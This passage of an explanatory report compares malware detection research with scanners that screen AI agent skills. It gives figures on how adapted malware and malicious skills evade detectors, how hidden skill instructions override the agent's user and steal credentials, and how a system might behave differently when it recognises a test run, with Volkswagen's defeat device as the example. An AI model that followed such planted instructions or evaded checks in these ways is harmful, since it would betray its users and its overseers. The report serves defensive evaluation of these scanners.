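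When Aghakhani and colleagues packed 613 Microsoft programs from a fresh copy of Windows 10 with one commercial packer, more than ten antivirus products flagged 564 of them.

Errors like these can also spread to later detectors. Many researchers use VirusTotal's verdicts as labels, so a packed benign program that several products flag by mistake can become an example of malware in the next training set. Such mistakes make the next detector harsher on honest authors, unlike those of the marketplace that recorded every missed system as safe and made its rule more lenient with each update.

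The engines may have improved since 2019, but the underlying limit remains. *Distilling LLM Ensemble Annotations for Weakly Supervised Malware Classification Using QLoRA* (2026) describes static features as highly sensitive to packing, encryption and obfuscation. If static analysis can't read a file, it provides no basis for placing the file in the high or low tier. The result should be "unknown", and a triage scheme needs somewhere to send such cases. Aghakhani and colleagues recommend combining static and dynamic analysis.

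### How many detections survive adaptation

Ordinary ageing and packing make detectors worse even when the author isn't responding to a particular detector. Losses grow when the author is.

*EMBER2024* (2025) is a benchmark for detecting real malware. Its more than 3.2 million files include a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal missed at first. The detector released with the benchmark catches 94.5% of malware in the ordinary test files at a 1% false-positive rate. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that this detector performs substantially worse on the challenge set. That set contains only files other products had missed, so the drop shows performance on the hardest cases rather than on average. Some of the files may also have been missed because they were new rather than because anyone had disguised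 them.

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of adaptation because researchers can compare the same malware before and after it is adapted. Aghakhani and colleagues trained a classifier with a fair mix of packers, so that it missed only 5.3% of malware, though it wrongly flagged 9.7% of benign programs. They then adapted the 2,494 malicious programs it had caught, and the classifier missed 2,483 of them (99.6%).

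Herzog and colleagues ran a broader test on their Android data, with five simulated attackers who knew different amounts about the detector. The evasion rate is the share of malware the detector would otherwise have caught that gets through after adaptation. These are the averages for detectors with no built-in guarantee against such attacks:

| What the attacker could use | Average evasion rate |
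|---|---|
| Only the detector's verdicts | 62% |
| Verdicts and the kinds of features it reads | 83% |
| Repeated queries, by two different methods | 61% and 90% |
| Full knowledge of the detector | 96% |

If a detector catches 60 of 100 malicious apps, an attacker with full knowledge of the detector can get about 58 of those 60 past it. Keeping the detector secret helps, but much less than a marketplace operator might hope, because even the least informed attacker got most of its malware through.

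These figures come from a stress test. Each attacker could make up to 100 changes to an app, and Herzog and colleagues used earlier work to calculate how the changes would affect the detector's features instead of rebuilding every app. But they limited the attackers to one broad kind of change, and real malware authors can make others. The rates in practice could therefore be higher or lower.

Competitions have begun to score detectors on how much malware they catch after attackers adapt it. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes one held that year at a machine learning security conference, with separate tracks for attacks and for change over time. In one attack track, entries qualified only if their false-positive rate was at most 1%, and the winner was the one that caught the most adapted malware. Detection rates without an attack were used only to break ties. A buyer of triage software could reasonably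 ask for its detection rate after builders adapt.

### Scores that harmless-looking content can't lower

An ordinary classifier lets signs of safety offset signs of risk. Suppose a scanner adds 3 points to an agent skill's risk score for a suspicious instruction and subtracts 2 points each for tidy documentation and a standard licence. The total is −1, so the skill passes despite the suspicious instruction. Herzog and colleagues recall that spam filters had this weakness more than twenty years ago.

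A monotonic classifier doesn't give credit for reassuring features. Let x and x′ list the features of two files, and let f be the classifier's score. The classifier is monotonic if

f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x ≤ x′ for every feature

so adding a feature can raise the score or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. In the example, the skill would keep its 3 points no matter how tidy its documentation was.

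Incer and colleagues tested this idea in 2018 on 1.1 million Windows programs. They first asked which features an author can change easily, and in which direction. An author can add a file operation that does nothing, for example, but may break the program by removing one that it needs. They dropped the features that authors can switch on and off at will and trained a monotonic classifier on the remaining 8 of 13 categories. At a false-positive rate of about 1%, it caught 61.9% of malware on average, compared with 74.6% for an ordinary classifier that used every feature. The difference, which Incer and colleagues call the cost of security, comes partly from the monotonic rule and partly from the discarded features.

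A team can avoid most of that loss in detection by running both classifiers and flagging a file if either one does. Each classifier needs a slightly higher threshold for flagging files, because their false alarms add up. One pair caught 73% of malware with about 1% false positives, nearly as much as the ordinary classifier alone. The monotonic classifier accounted for 56 percentage points of that, and those detections would survive any attack that Incer and colleagues' assumptions allow. The pair would lose the other 17 points if malware authors adapted.

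Microsoft has used monotonic models in its antivirus service since late 2018, alongside ordinary ones. The monotonic models catch less malware overall, but Microsoft says one of them protects an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else catches. It doesn't say how many false alarms they cause.

The guarantee depends on correct judgements about what malware authors can do. Incer and colleagues assume that they can't get a trusted company's digital signature, so their classifier treats the lack of one as suspicious. They accept only signers that, in their data, had signed at least 100 benign programs and no malicious ones. Microsoft's monotonic models ignore signatures, because some attackers have impersonated real businesses to obtain valid certificates. The guarantee doesn't cover an author who can acquire a feature that the classifier treats as reassuring.

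How much performance a detector loses by being monotonic varies a good deal with its design. Herzog and colleagues compared the F1 scores of monotonic and ordinary versions of four Android detectors when nobody was attacking. Drebin lost 23% of its score, a detector built from decision trees lost 37%, DeepDrebin lost 65%, and their own design, MalSets, lost 20%. None of the five attackers got any detected malware past the monotonic versions. The monotonic versions score lower because they discard evidence that is useful when authors are honest. If a benign app has every feature of a malicious one plus some harmless ones, a monotonic classifier has to rate it at least as suspicious.

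MalSets gives no guarantee if a malware author can remove the malicious features or hide them from the program that reads the file. It also doesn't stop someone from tampering with the training data.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) generalizes these results. Developers can make a detector robust by using either any classifier with features that the attacker can't easily change, or a monotonic classifier with features that the attacker can only increase. The paper also proves that any robust classifier is equivalent to a monotonic one with suitably processed features. The choice of features therefore matters more than the type of model.

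### Features an author can't drop, and retraining on adapted samples

In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) looked for features that malware needs. They call a feature "conserved" if a malware author can't change it by itself without breaking the harmful function. They found that standard statistical methods don't identify these features, and developed an algorithm that does. A feature can predict malware well just because past malware authors shared a habit, as with the spurious features in strategic classification.

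Tong and colleagues then studied adversarial training, which adds adapted samples to the training data and retrains the classifier until it catches them. They used four detectors of malicious PDFs, two that analyze a document's structure and two that analyze its content. Training against a real attack made a detector resist that attack but left it vulnerable to others. Training against simulated changes to the features worked for the content detectors, but it worked for the structural detectors only when the simulation kept the conserved features fixed. Detectors trained with those features fixed also resisted a range of other attacks, including some that defeated the conserved features.

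A marketplace that only trains its scanner on past disguises may therefore gain little protection against new ones. Modeling the features a builder can't give up works better.

Relying on such features reduces recall when nobody is adapting, as Incer and colleagues' discarded categories show. Retraining has a different drawback. Herzog and colleagues measured it by having the attacker with full knowledge adapt every malicious app. One version of the test kept the adapted apps out of the training data, while another made them eligible for the 400 correct labels given each month.

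| Detector | F1, no attack | Evasion rate, no adapted apps in training | Evasion rate, adapted apps in training | F1 under attack, adapted apps in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.305 | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Random forest | 0.383 | 100% | 79.6% | 0.075 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.375 | 100% | 55.4% | 0.174 |
| DRMD, a newer neural network | 0.436 | 100% | 26.0% | 0.323 |
| Ordinary version of MalSets | 0.481 | 96.5% | 24.5% | 0.367 |
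| MalSets | 0.384 | 0% | 0% | 0.384 |

Retraining helped only some detectors. Drebin was useless in both versions of the test, even though it received as many new labels as the others. Even DRMD and the ordinary version of MalSets lost about a quarter of their F1 score.

The choice between the two versions of MalSets depends on how many malicious authors adapt. The ordinary version is ahead by 0.097 when there is no attack, but the monotonic version is ahead by 0.017 when every malicious author adapts. That lead grew to 0.081 in a harder test that made adapted apps less likely to reach an analyst. The monotonic version also keeps its guarantee in months when analysts are busy or wrong, while retraining works only if someone finds the adapted samples and labels them correctly.

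### What carries over to AI deployments

Builders of agent skills have almost the same incentives as malware authors. They control all of a skill's files and can privately run an open-source scanner such as Cisco's before submitting it. Microsoft responded to this kind of testing by keeping many of its models on its own servers, so attackers must either skip testing or test where Microsoft can observe them. A marketplace could do the same with some of its checks. But it would also have to limit or watch repeated submissions, because attackers in Herzog and colleagues' experiment who could see only verdicts still got 62% of initially detected malware through.

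Some triage schemes are already monotonic. ARC is, because its tier depends on the highest score, but AgentRiskBOM and Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment are not, because both give credit for declared safeguards. However, a monotonic rule only stops builders from lowering the score by adding things. On a form, they can just as easily leave out the dangerous answer. The malware results therefore support ARC's rule only where the inputs are facts that the builder can't easily remove and that someone else can check.

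In an AI deployment, permissions and connections are the best candidates for a scanner to count. Incer and colleagues point out that ransomware has to read and write most of the files on a disk. Similarly, an agent that steals customers' addresses needs access to them and a way to send them out. A scanner that counts permissions and connections, and doesn't lower the risk score for good documentation, should be harder to fool than one that judges the tone of the instructions.

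Plain-language instructions are harder to deal with than code. A program has to call particular functions to do particular things, whereas a builder can phrase the same harmful instruction in countless ways that need not share particular words. Newer detectors cope better with unfamiliar text. In Herzog and colleagues' data, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period had never appeared in the training year. When they replaced a fixed list of features with a language model's numerical representation of each string, F1 without an attack rose from 0.46 to 0.48. But this gave little protection against deliberate disguise, since the attacker with full knowledge still got 96.5% of detected malware past the new detector.

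Harm may also come from how someone uses a deployment, in which case its files contain nothing to detect. The address thief's agent can match the furniture retailer's file for file, and a monotonic classifier can't separate them any better than an ordinary classifier can. Malware detection has a milder form of this problem, because some legitimate programs behave suspiciously. Aghakhani and colleagues mention computer games, which prevent cheating with some of the same techniques that malware uses.

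A marketplace sets its own terms, so it can require builders to submit readable files and refuse a skill that static analysis can't inspect. Antivirus companies can't make the software industry stop packing. Requiring readable files would inconvenience some honest builders who want to protect their code. It also wouldn't help with a deployment that relies on a remote service or a large model, since readable files reveal little about what either will do.

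Retraining is likely to transfer worst, because it needs many labelled examples of malicious deployments. About 10% of the apps in Herzog and colleagues' data were malware, so a random batch of 400 would contain around 40 malicious apps. If 0.16% of agent skills are malicious, as estimated earlier, labelling a random 400 each month would turn up about two malicious skills every three months. A marketplace would find more by labelling the most suspicious skills first, but most of those would be of kinds its scanner already flags. At a 0.16% base rate, even a scanner with the 94.5% recall and 1% false-positive rate of the *EMBER2024* detector would be wrong about roughly seven of every eight skills it flagged.

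Each wrong label also matters more when there are so few examples. Antivirus researchers can compare many products' verdicts on millions of files, though those verdicts are imperfect. A skill scanner trained on the 157 confirmed malicious cases would be learning partly from 62 cases that Yang and colleagues didn't judge clearly malicious.

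## How scanners of AI agent skills perform against malicious publishers

Marketplaces for agent skills provide the closest direct evidence on whether risk triage still works when builders try to game it. Skills are AI components that automated scanners check mostly without running them, and some publishers disguise harmful skills as useful ones. Once a user installs a skill, the agent loads its instructions whenever they seem relevant to a task and follows them with the user's access to files, passwords and accounts. Any scripts that come with the skill run on the user's computer with the same access.

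### From 98,380 skills to 157

Liu, Chen and colleagues found their 157 malicious skills among 98,380 that they downloaded from two community registries in January 2026. They first searched every skill for 14 patterns, such as password-collecting code or instructions that tell the agent to override its user. Most of the patterns were known from documented attacks. The researchers used fixed rules to search the code and a language model to help read the plain-language instructions.

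They then ran each of the 4,287 matching skills in an isolated container for up to a minute, with fake passwords as bait. If a skill did something suspicious, such as sending a fake password to an outside server, two researchers examined the evidence separately. They confirmed the skill as malicious only if both thought it at least probable.

| Stage | Skills left | Share later confirmed as malicious |
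|---|---|---|
| Collected from the registries | 98,380 | 0.16% |
| Matched a static pattern | 4,287 | 3.7% |
| Did something suspicious when run | 762 | 20.6% |
| Confirmed by both researchers | 157 | |

The static patterns removed 96% of the skills and made malicious ones 23 times as common among those left. The test run made them another 5.6 times as common. Even then, the researchers confirmed only one in five of the skills that reached them as malicious. Most of the other 605 were legitimate security tools, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's defences.

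Liu, Chen and colleagues report a much larger gain from running the skills. They put the precision of their behavioural verification at 99.6%, against at most 1.1% for Cisco's scanner, the best static-only baseline. But the two figures come from different populations. The 99.6% comes from a test set of 150 malicious and 150 benign skills. The 1.1% is for the full collection, where malicious skills are rare, and is the precision Cisco's scanner would have if it had found all 157 of them.

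The malicious examples in that test set also came from skills the pipeline had already confirmed as malicious, and the benign ones came from skills that matched none of its patterns. The test set therefore contained none of the 605 legitimate or doubtful skills that had looked suspicious when run.

On the full collection, the automated stages had a precision of 20.6%, nearly 19 times as high as 1.1%. This comparison is biased towards the pipeline, because a malicious skill that only Cisco's scanner found would count as a false alarm.

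Liu, Chen and colleagues looked for missed malicious skills only among those that had matched a static pattern but that they had not confirmed as malicious. This recheck suggested that there were about 80 more. It could not reveal any malicious skills among the 94,093 that matched no pattern. They classed these as likely benign and ran only the few they needed as benign examples for the test set.

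The recall of the static patterns is unknown. Finding nothing malicious in 150 random skills is compatible with a true rate of up to 2%, which would mean about 1,900 malicious skills among the 94,093, twelve times as many as the study confirmed. The researchers also replaced 12 of their benign examples because they disagreed about them, and missed malicious skills are likely to be among such doubtful cases. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one unflagged skill in 1,000 is malicious, they would have had to examine about 3,000 and find none malicious.

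Shen and colleagues found a similarly low rate of harmful items in OpenAI's GPT Store, which offers customised versions of ChatGPT. They collected 755,297 custom GPTs and identified 2,051 (0.27%) that violated policy, according to Liu, Chen and colleagues. The violations included harmful content and privacy leaks, so the count covers more than deliberate attacks. Custom GPTs also run on a server rather than the user's computer, which limits the damage they can do.

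### A few publishers behind many skills

One publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 confirmed malicious skills, or 54.1%. These 85 skills impersonated 85 different brands but shared 26 lines of text. Of the 85, 83 also matched two of the static patterns, collecting passwords and downloading code from elsewhere. Only 5 of the other 72 malicious skills matched both. A scanner that looked only for this combination would find 56% of the confirmed malicious skills, but only 7% of those from other publishers.

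Liu, Chen and colleagues point out that a marketplace could catch this publisher with very little effort by comparing skills with one another. Nobody would need to work out what the shared lines do. The comparison would miss a careful publisher with a single skill, who may be more dangerous.

Attackers also republished some malicious skills on ClawHub under new names or accounts. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) examined 3,984 skills for the security company Snyk and confirmed 76 malicious ones, counting each copy separately. One party had generated more than 40 skills that followed the same pattern. Eight of the 76 were still available when Snyk published the report.

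The number of skills a marketplace has removed is a poor measure of safety because publishers can upload the same skills again. A marketplace that keeps a copy of each skill it removes can recognise the skill when it comes back. If it only deletes the listing, its scanners have to detect the skill again, and they may have missed it the first time.

Only 15 of the 157 skills studied by Liu, Chen and colleagues contained obfuscated code, which is written to hide what it does. But 115 (73%) did something that their documentation did not mention, most often connecting to an undisclosed server. About 84% of the harmful patterns were in the plain-language instruction file, compared with 8.5% in scripts, so a scanner that checks only code would miss most of them.

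The study also found undocumented functions in 73% of the malicious skills, which suggests that comparing what skills do with what they claim to do would expose most of the known malicious ones. It reports that these functions become more common as attacks become more sophisticated, appearing in none of the 25 basic skills, 86% of the 122 intermediate ones and all 10 advanced ones. This breakdown is less useful than the overall figure because the researchers did not class a skill as basic if it had an undocumented function, or as advanced if it had none.

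Sorting skills by severity would rank advanced skills below basic ones only if the rule averaged severity. Liu, Chen and colleagues warn that such sorting would miss the most sophisticated attacks, because a smaller share of the harmful patterns in advanced skills was critical or high-severity (60%, against 71% in basic skills). But advanced skills had more harmful patterns on average (7.3, against 2.8), so they had about 4.4 serious patterns each, against 2.0 in basic skills. A rule based on the worst finding, like ARC's, or on the number of serious findings would not rank advanced skills lower.

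### How the choice of sample can favour a scanner

Locate-and-Judge scans for harmful instructions buried in long, ordinary-looking text. A small language model reads the whole skill and picks out the five passages that draw most of its attention (the weight a model gives to each part of a text). A larger model then judges only those passages. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* reports that scanning 134,934 skills from three marketplaces this way cost about $34, compared with an estimated $76 for having the larger model read every skill in full.

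Two of the developers reviewed 359 flagged skills and reached these verdicts:

| Verdict | Skills |
|---|---|
| Malicious, posing as an ordinary tool | 82 |
| Malicious and conspicuous | 49 |
| Tool for security research or attacks, not aimed at its user | 80 |
| False alarm | 27 |
| Disputed | 121 |

The developers calculated a precision of 83% from the 131 malicious skills and the 27 false alarms. They left out the security tools and the disputed cases, which a marketplace would also have to review. The confirmed malicious skills make up 36% of all 359 flags. The share would be 70% if every disputed skill were malicious.

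The 121 disputed cases also show how hard it is to label skills. The two reviewers read each skill in full, without running it, but could not settle a third of them. In the study by Liu, Chen and colleagues, researchers who had logs from test runs agreed 94.5% of the time. The two groups judged different skills, but the runtime evidence probably made agreement easier.

The developers then compared Locate-and-Judge with two production scanners on 65 malicious and 13 benign skills from the reviewed flags. Locate-and-Judge had a recall of 0.95, compared with 0.20 for SkillSpector and 0.15 for Cisco's scanner.

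Drawing the sample from flagged skills inflates the measured recall of the scanner that flagged them. Suppose there are 100 malicious skills, and scanners A and B each find 50, with 10 in common. Both have a recall of 50%. If researchers test the scanners only on the malicious skills that A flagged, A's measured recall is 100% and B's is 20%. If they use the malicious skills that B flagged instead, the scores are reversed.

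The Locate-and-Judge study drew its sample from skills flagged either by Locate-and-Judge or by the same large model reading each skill in full, so the sample could not include a malicious skill that both methods missed. The developers also left most attacks in code outside the study's scope, which gave other scanners little credit for finding them. The 13 benign skills biased the results against Locate-and-Judge instead, because they came from false alarms. It wrongly flagged 7 of them, but the rate would be much lower on ordinary skills.

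In an earlier laboratory test, Locate-and-Judge found 11 of 21 malicious skills, a recall of 52%, far below 95%. It raised no false alarms among 120 benign skills. The developers had planted the harmful instructions in ordinary skills themselves, so they knew which skills were malicious without relying on any scanner. The lower recall suggests that the sampling may have mattered a lot, although the planted attacks may have been harder to find than real ones, and 21 is a small number.

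The overlap between the two methods gives a rough estimate of how many malicious skills both missed. Locate-and-Judge found 109 of the 131 malicious skills, and the full reading found 59 of those 109, or 54%. If the full reading also found 54% of all the malicious skills in the marketplaces, its total of 81 means there were about 150, or about 19 more than the reviewers confirmed. Both methods rely on the same large model and probably make some of the same mistakes, so the true number is likely to be higher.

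The developers attribute the production scanners' low recall to disguise, but the sample provides little evidence for this. They classed 58 of the 65 malicious skills as overt, and SkillSpector missed 45 of those while Cisco's scanner missed 49. Of the other seven, which were disguised, SkillSpector found none and Cisco's scanner found one. The developers must have used a broader definition of "overt" here than in the full review, where they counted only 49 conspicuous skills among 131.

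Disguise made a difference in the full set, however. Locate-and-Judge found 68 of the 82 skills that posed as ordinary tools, whereas reading each skill in full found 37. The developers suggest that a full reading dilutes the warning signs when a harmful passage sits among pages of ordinary documentation.

Snyk's results have the same weakness. Its detectors caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had confirmed those skills by reviewing flagged ones, and did not have time to review every flag. The detectors raised no serious alarms on the 100 most-used skills from Skills.sh, which are probably easier to clear than obscure ones. The researchers caution that these rates hold only for their test set.

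### One scanner with recall from 2.5% to 97%

Cisco's scanner had a much higher recall, 0.91, in Truong-Le and colleagues' November 2026 benchmark of 140 skills, but it also flagged 33 of the 60 benign skills.

They also tested two general-purpose tools not designed for skills. A set of rules for YARA, a program that searches files for known patterns, had the same recall of 0.91 but flagged 49 of the 60 benign skills. Microsoft's OSS-Detect-Backdoor flagged 26 of the 80 malicious skills and 17 of the benign ones. On average, it raised more alerts for benign skills (11.7) than for malicious ones (6.3).

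Other studies have measured recall for Cisco's scanner outside the range of 15% to 91%. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a recall of 2.5% on skills from three sources, and *SkillSentry* (2026) reports 97% for a version of the scanner that includes a language model. The last column of the table gives the odds multiplier for each test, which is recall divided by the false-positive rate.

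| Test | Settings of Cisco's scanner | Recall | False-positive rate | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | No language model, only serious alerts count | 2.5% | 1.1% | 2.3 |
| Locate-and-Judge sample | Standard | 15% | 0 of 13 | Too few benign skills |
| *MalSkillBench* | No language model | 36% | 9.6% | 3.7 |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | No language model, any alert counts | 91% | 55% | 1.7 |
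| Truong-Le and colleagues | With a small language model | 85% | 67% | 1.3 |
| *MalSkillBench* | With GPT-5.4-mini | 93% | 37% | 2.5 |
| *SkillSentry* | With a language model | 97% | 43% to 54% | 1.8 to 2.3 |

The false-positive rate in the last row is the range for all the scanners in that test that use language models or agents.

Recall varies almost 40-fold in this table, but the multiplier stays between 1.3 and 3.7. The rows differ mostly in how readily the scanner raises an alarm, and much less in how well it separates malicious skills from benign ones. If the odds that a skill is malicious are 1 to 624 before the scan, even the largest multiplier raises them only to about 1 to 170.

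Much of the variation comes from the threshold for counting a skill as flagged. Truong-Le and colleagues flagged a skill if Cisco's scanner raised a single alert of any severity. The median number of alerts was one for both malicious and benign skills. Requiring two alerts would have reduced recall from 91% to below 50%, and the false-positive rate from 55% to below 25%. Wang and colleagues counted only high or critical alerts, and gave the scanner only each skill's main instruction file, so it could not find anything in separate scripts.

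"Cisco's scanner" can refer to different configurations, because it can run with or without a language model, the user chooses which model, and its rules change between versions. In *MalSkillBench*, adding GPT-5.4-mini raised recall from 36% to 93% and the false-positive rate from 9.6% to 37%. When Truong-Le and colleagues added a much smaller model, Qwen3 8B, the scanner found five fewer malicious skills and flagged seven more benign ones.

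A scanner's measured recall also depends on which malicious skills are in the test. Without a language model, Cisco's scanner found 47% of the *MalSkillBench* skills whose harm was in code, but 19% of those whose harm was in instructions. A tester could get any recall between those figures by changing the mix of the two types.

VirusTotal's recall in *MalSkillBench* changed even more, from 21.6% on the full benchmark, most of which researchers had generated to cover many types of attack, to 87.9% on the 703 malicious skills from public marketplaces. Of these, it found 99.3% of the 609 designed to install malware but only 3 of the 33 that stole passwords and other credentials. A marketplace that judged VirusTotal by past attacks would consider it one of the best scanners available until attackers changed their methods. Cisco's scanner without a language model did worse on the marketplace skills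 than on the full benchmark.

However, different samples can't fully explain the high recall that Truong-Le and colleagues found. About half of their malicious skills came from *MalSkillBench*, where the same scanner without a language model had a recall of 36%. Finding 36% of that half and every skill in the other half would give an overall recall of 68%. The rest of the difference must come mainly from the threshold, the version or other settings.

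Benign samples can be just as misleading. Wang and colleagues trained simple detectors on the wording of skills. When they split all their skills at random into training and test sets, the best detector wrongly flagged 9.4% of benign skills. When they tested it on skills from sources it had not trained on, it still found 95.6% of malicious skills but flagged 62.4% of benign ones. The detector had learned what benign skills from familiar sources look like, and often treated unfamiliar ones as malicious. Balancing the sources and labels in the training data lowered this false-positive rate only to 43.3%. In a marketplace, these errors would most affect honest publishers whose skills follow unfamiliar conventions.

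A single accuracy figure gives very little information about a scanner. A recall figure is useful only alongside the false-positive rate from the same test, the threshold, the scanner's version and language model, and details of who chose the samples and how. A marketplace can reduce this uncertainty by testing scanners on its own recent submissions, including ones that no scanner flagged.

Even complete figures of this kind don't measure resistance to gaming. Truong-Le and colleagues did not test skills adapted to evade their scanners, and Wang and colleagues cite research in which skills designed to evade scanners succeeded. Training data can also get past safety checks. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that it can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

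### What ClawHub's scanners miss

In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) estimated the recall of ClawHub's scanners from a sample that included skills none of them had flagged. ClawHub had grown from 33,399 skills to 65,175 in 91 days. Each listing showed results from three scanners: VirusTotal, a static analyser and one based on a language model. The results conflicted for 38% of the skills that all three had checked (23,702 of 61,990).

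*ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) examined 67,453 skill versions and found that 81.9% of the flagged ones were flagged by only one scanner. Malicious verdicts were usually based on malware in a skill's code, whereas SkillSpector mainly looks for risky instructions. Requiring the scanners to agree would therefore discard many correct flags along with the false ones.

To measure the scanners' accuracy, Xiong and Zhang selected 180 skills, including 100 that no scanner had flagged. Two people with experience in software security read them without seeing the scan results, then discussed the cases on which they disagreed. They decided that 69 of the 180 raised a concern that a human should review. After weighting the sample to represent the 276 skills it was drawn from, Xiong and Zhang estimated that recall, the share of skills needing review that a scanner flagged, ranged from 22% for the worst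 scanner to 61% for the best.

These estimates cover more than malice, since an honest publisher's careless handling of passwords could also justify a review. That broader standard suits triage. However, the 276 skills are not typical of ClawHub, because Xiong and Zhang kept only those whose current files exactly matched an archived copy from March, which excluded new and recently updated skills.

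User feedback on ClawHub adds little to the scanners' results, since about 78% of skills had neither a star nor a comment. Of the skills that Xiong and Zhang could evaluate, 85% showed signs of at least one privileged ability, such as reading files, running commands or using the network. That figure is probably too high, because their method matches patterns in the text and can count a web address as network access.

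Still, a rule that raised a skill's tier for any such ability would put most skills on ClawHub in the high tier. Malware research recommends permissions and connections as hard-to-fake features, but they are too common among skills to be useful one at a time. *MalSkillBench* argues that scanners should instead judge whether a skill's advertised task justifies the access it requests. A static scanner has to base that judgment largely on the skill's description, which the publisher writes.

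## Running the system and checking it again after changes

Running a deployment provides evidence for triage that the builder didn't write. The builder of the furniture retailer's agent can claim on the form that it only answers questions about orders, but a test run records which addresses the agent writes to. Although the builder still controls the files, the system now has to behave well during the test as well as look harmless on paper.

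Test runs take longer than reading files, so they usually come second. A study of 98,380 agent skills found 157 malicious ones, and test runs were done on the 4,287 that matched a suspicious pattern. This order saves time, but a malicious deployment that the first stage misses is never run, so a builder has to get past only one of the two stages. If the first stage catches 90% of malicious deployments and the second catches 80% of those that reach it, together they catch 72%.

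### What a sandbox check records

A sandbox is a closed environment where a program can run without reaching anything valuable. Truong-Le and colleagues used one in their November 2026 benchmark of 140 skills:

- They copied each skill into an isolated container, under an account with limited rights, and took a snapshot of the files.
- An AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, tried out the skill on harmless dummy inputs for up to 300 seconds.
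- The agent skipped any instruction that could do real damage, and noted what the skill had asked for and why it refused.
- Separate software logged which programs ran, what network connections they attempted and which files changed.
- Other AI models compared these records with the skill's stated purpose and gave a verdict. If they couldn't decide after three rounds, a person would take over.

The security company Zenity (2026) describes a bolder design, in which its sandbox contains realistic decoys such as fake passwords and sensitive-looking files. If a skill sends a decoy password to an outside server, that is much stronger evidence than a skipped instruction, which leaves some doubt about what would have happened. The drawback is that hostile instructions actually run, so the sandbox has to keep them from affecting anything outside it. Zenity's announcement gives no recall or false-positive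 rate, so it's hard to say how much the decoys help.

Truong-Le and colleagues also give more weight to acts than to words. If the agent says that it refused to send a password, that alone doesn't show that the skill tried to steal one, because the agent may have been reading a security warning. The refusal counts for more if the instruction is in the skill's own files, and an act that appears in the logs counts for more again. Each suspicious pattern gets a score from 0 to 100 on this basis, and the scores combine as follows:

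runtime score = min(100, highest score + 0.1 × sum of the other scores + bonus)

The score gets a bonus of up to 15 points when independent pieces of evidence agree. Two patterns that score 49 and 40 give a combined score of 53 before any bonus, well above the cut-off of 35. As in ARC, the worst finding affects the score most. Truong-Le and colleagues haven't tested how much their results depend on the choice of weights.

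### How much the test run adds

Truong-Le and colleagues tested what each kind of evidence contributes by giving the same judging system four different sets of evidence about the same 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. They compared the results by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The last column gives the odds multiplier, recall divided by the false-positive rate.

| Evidence | Malicious skills found, of 80 | False alarms, of 60 | F1 | Odds multiplier |
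|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill's content alone | 54 | 21 | 0.70 | 1.9 |
| Content and static findings | 28 | 3 | 0.50 | 7 |
| Content and runtime evidence | 63 | 5 | 0.85 | 9 |
| All three | 68 | 5 | 0.89 | 10 |

Runtime evidence made the largest difference. It cut false alarms from 21 to 5 and revealed nine more malicious skills. Adding static findings revealed another five without losing any earlier detections, although a split that lopsided would happen by chance about one time in 16 if the static findings made no difference.

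F1 makes static findings look less useful than they would be in a marketplace. Adding them to the skIll's content lowered F1 from 0.70 to 0.50 because the system flagged fewer skills and missed 52 malicious ones. But 57% of the test skills were malicious. In a marketplace of 100,000 skills with 160 malicious ones, the system would find 108 of them using content alone and raise about 35,000 false alarms, a precision of 0.3%. With static findings added, it would find 56 and raise about 5,000 false alarms, a precision of 1.1%. A marketplace with few reviewers might therefore prefer the version with the lower F1.

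Running skills may also help less in practice than in this test. About half of the malicious skills came from *MalSkillBench*, which kept generated skills only if they misbehaved as expected in a sandbox, so the test probably includes too few skills that hide from sandboxes. The runtime evidence also includes comments by Claude Opus 4.8, while Qwen3.5 122B made the final judgement. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having a second capable model read the skill. Giving the judge Opus's written opinion without a test run would show how much.

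The same five skills were falsely flagged with and without static findings. One was a research tool that needed a password-like key to reach an online service and whose instructions included its supplier's normal installation command. Its runtime score was 27.5, below the cut-off, but the judging system classified it as malicious, with a final score of 92. The test run hadn't confirmed any malicious act, so the mistake was in how the evidence was interpreted.

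The system referred a case to human reviewers only if it couldn't reach a verdict. It reached one in all 140 cases, so reviewers had no chance to correct the 17 it got wrong. The 98,380-skill study handled this better by having two researchers examine every skill that did something suspicious when it ran, but that took far more work.

### Why one clean run doesn't clear a skill

Truong-Le and colleagues warn that seeing no malicious act in one run doesn't show that a skill is benign. The agent chooses which features to try, and might choose others next time. Some skills act maliciously only with a particular input, password or outside service, or after a delay. The safety rules also stop the agent from trying some paths. Each skill ran only once, so the benchmark can't show how much results vary between runs.

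At the full pipeline's recall and false-positive rate, a clean result still divides the odds that a skill is malicious by about six. A skill with a 10% chance of being malicious would have about a 2% chance afterwards. Whether that is low enough depends on what the skill can access.

Repeating the test helps if a run missed the harmful act by chance. If each run has a 50% chance of revealing the act, three independent runs would all miss it 12.5% of the time. But if the act depends on something the sandbox never provides, no run will reveal it, however many times the test is repeated.

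### When a builder designs for the test

The main objection to test runs is that a builder may design a system to recognise them. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars. In 2006, its engineers began designing an engine to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes how the engineers, realising they couldn't meet the limits and still attract enough customers, wrote software that recognised the published driving cycles of the official laboratory test. The car kept its emissions within the limit during a test, but on the road the software cut back the emission controls and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

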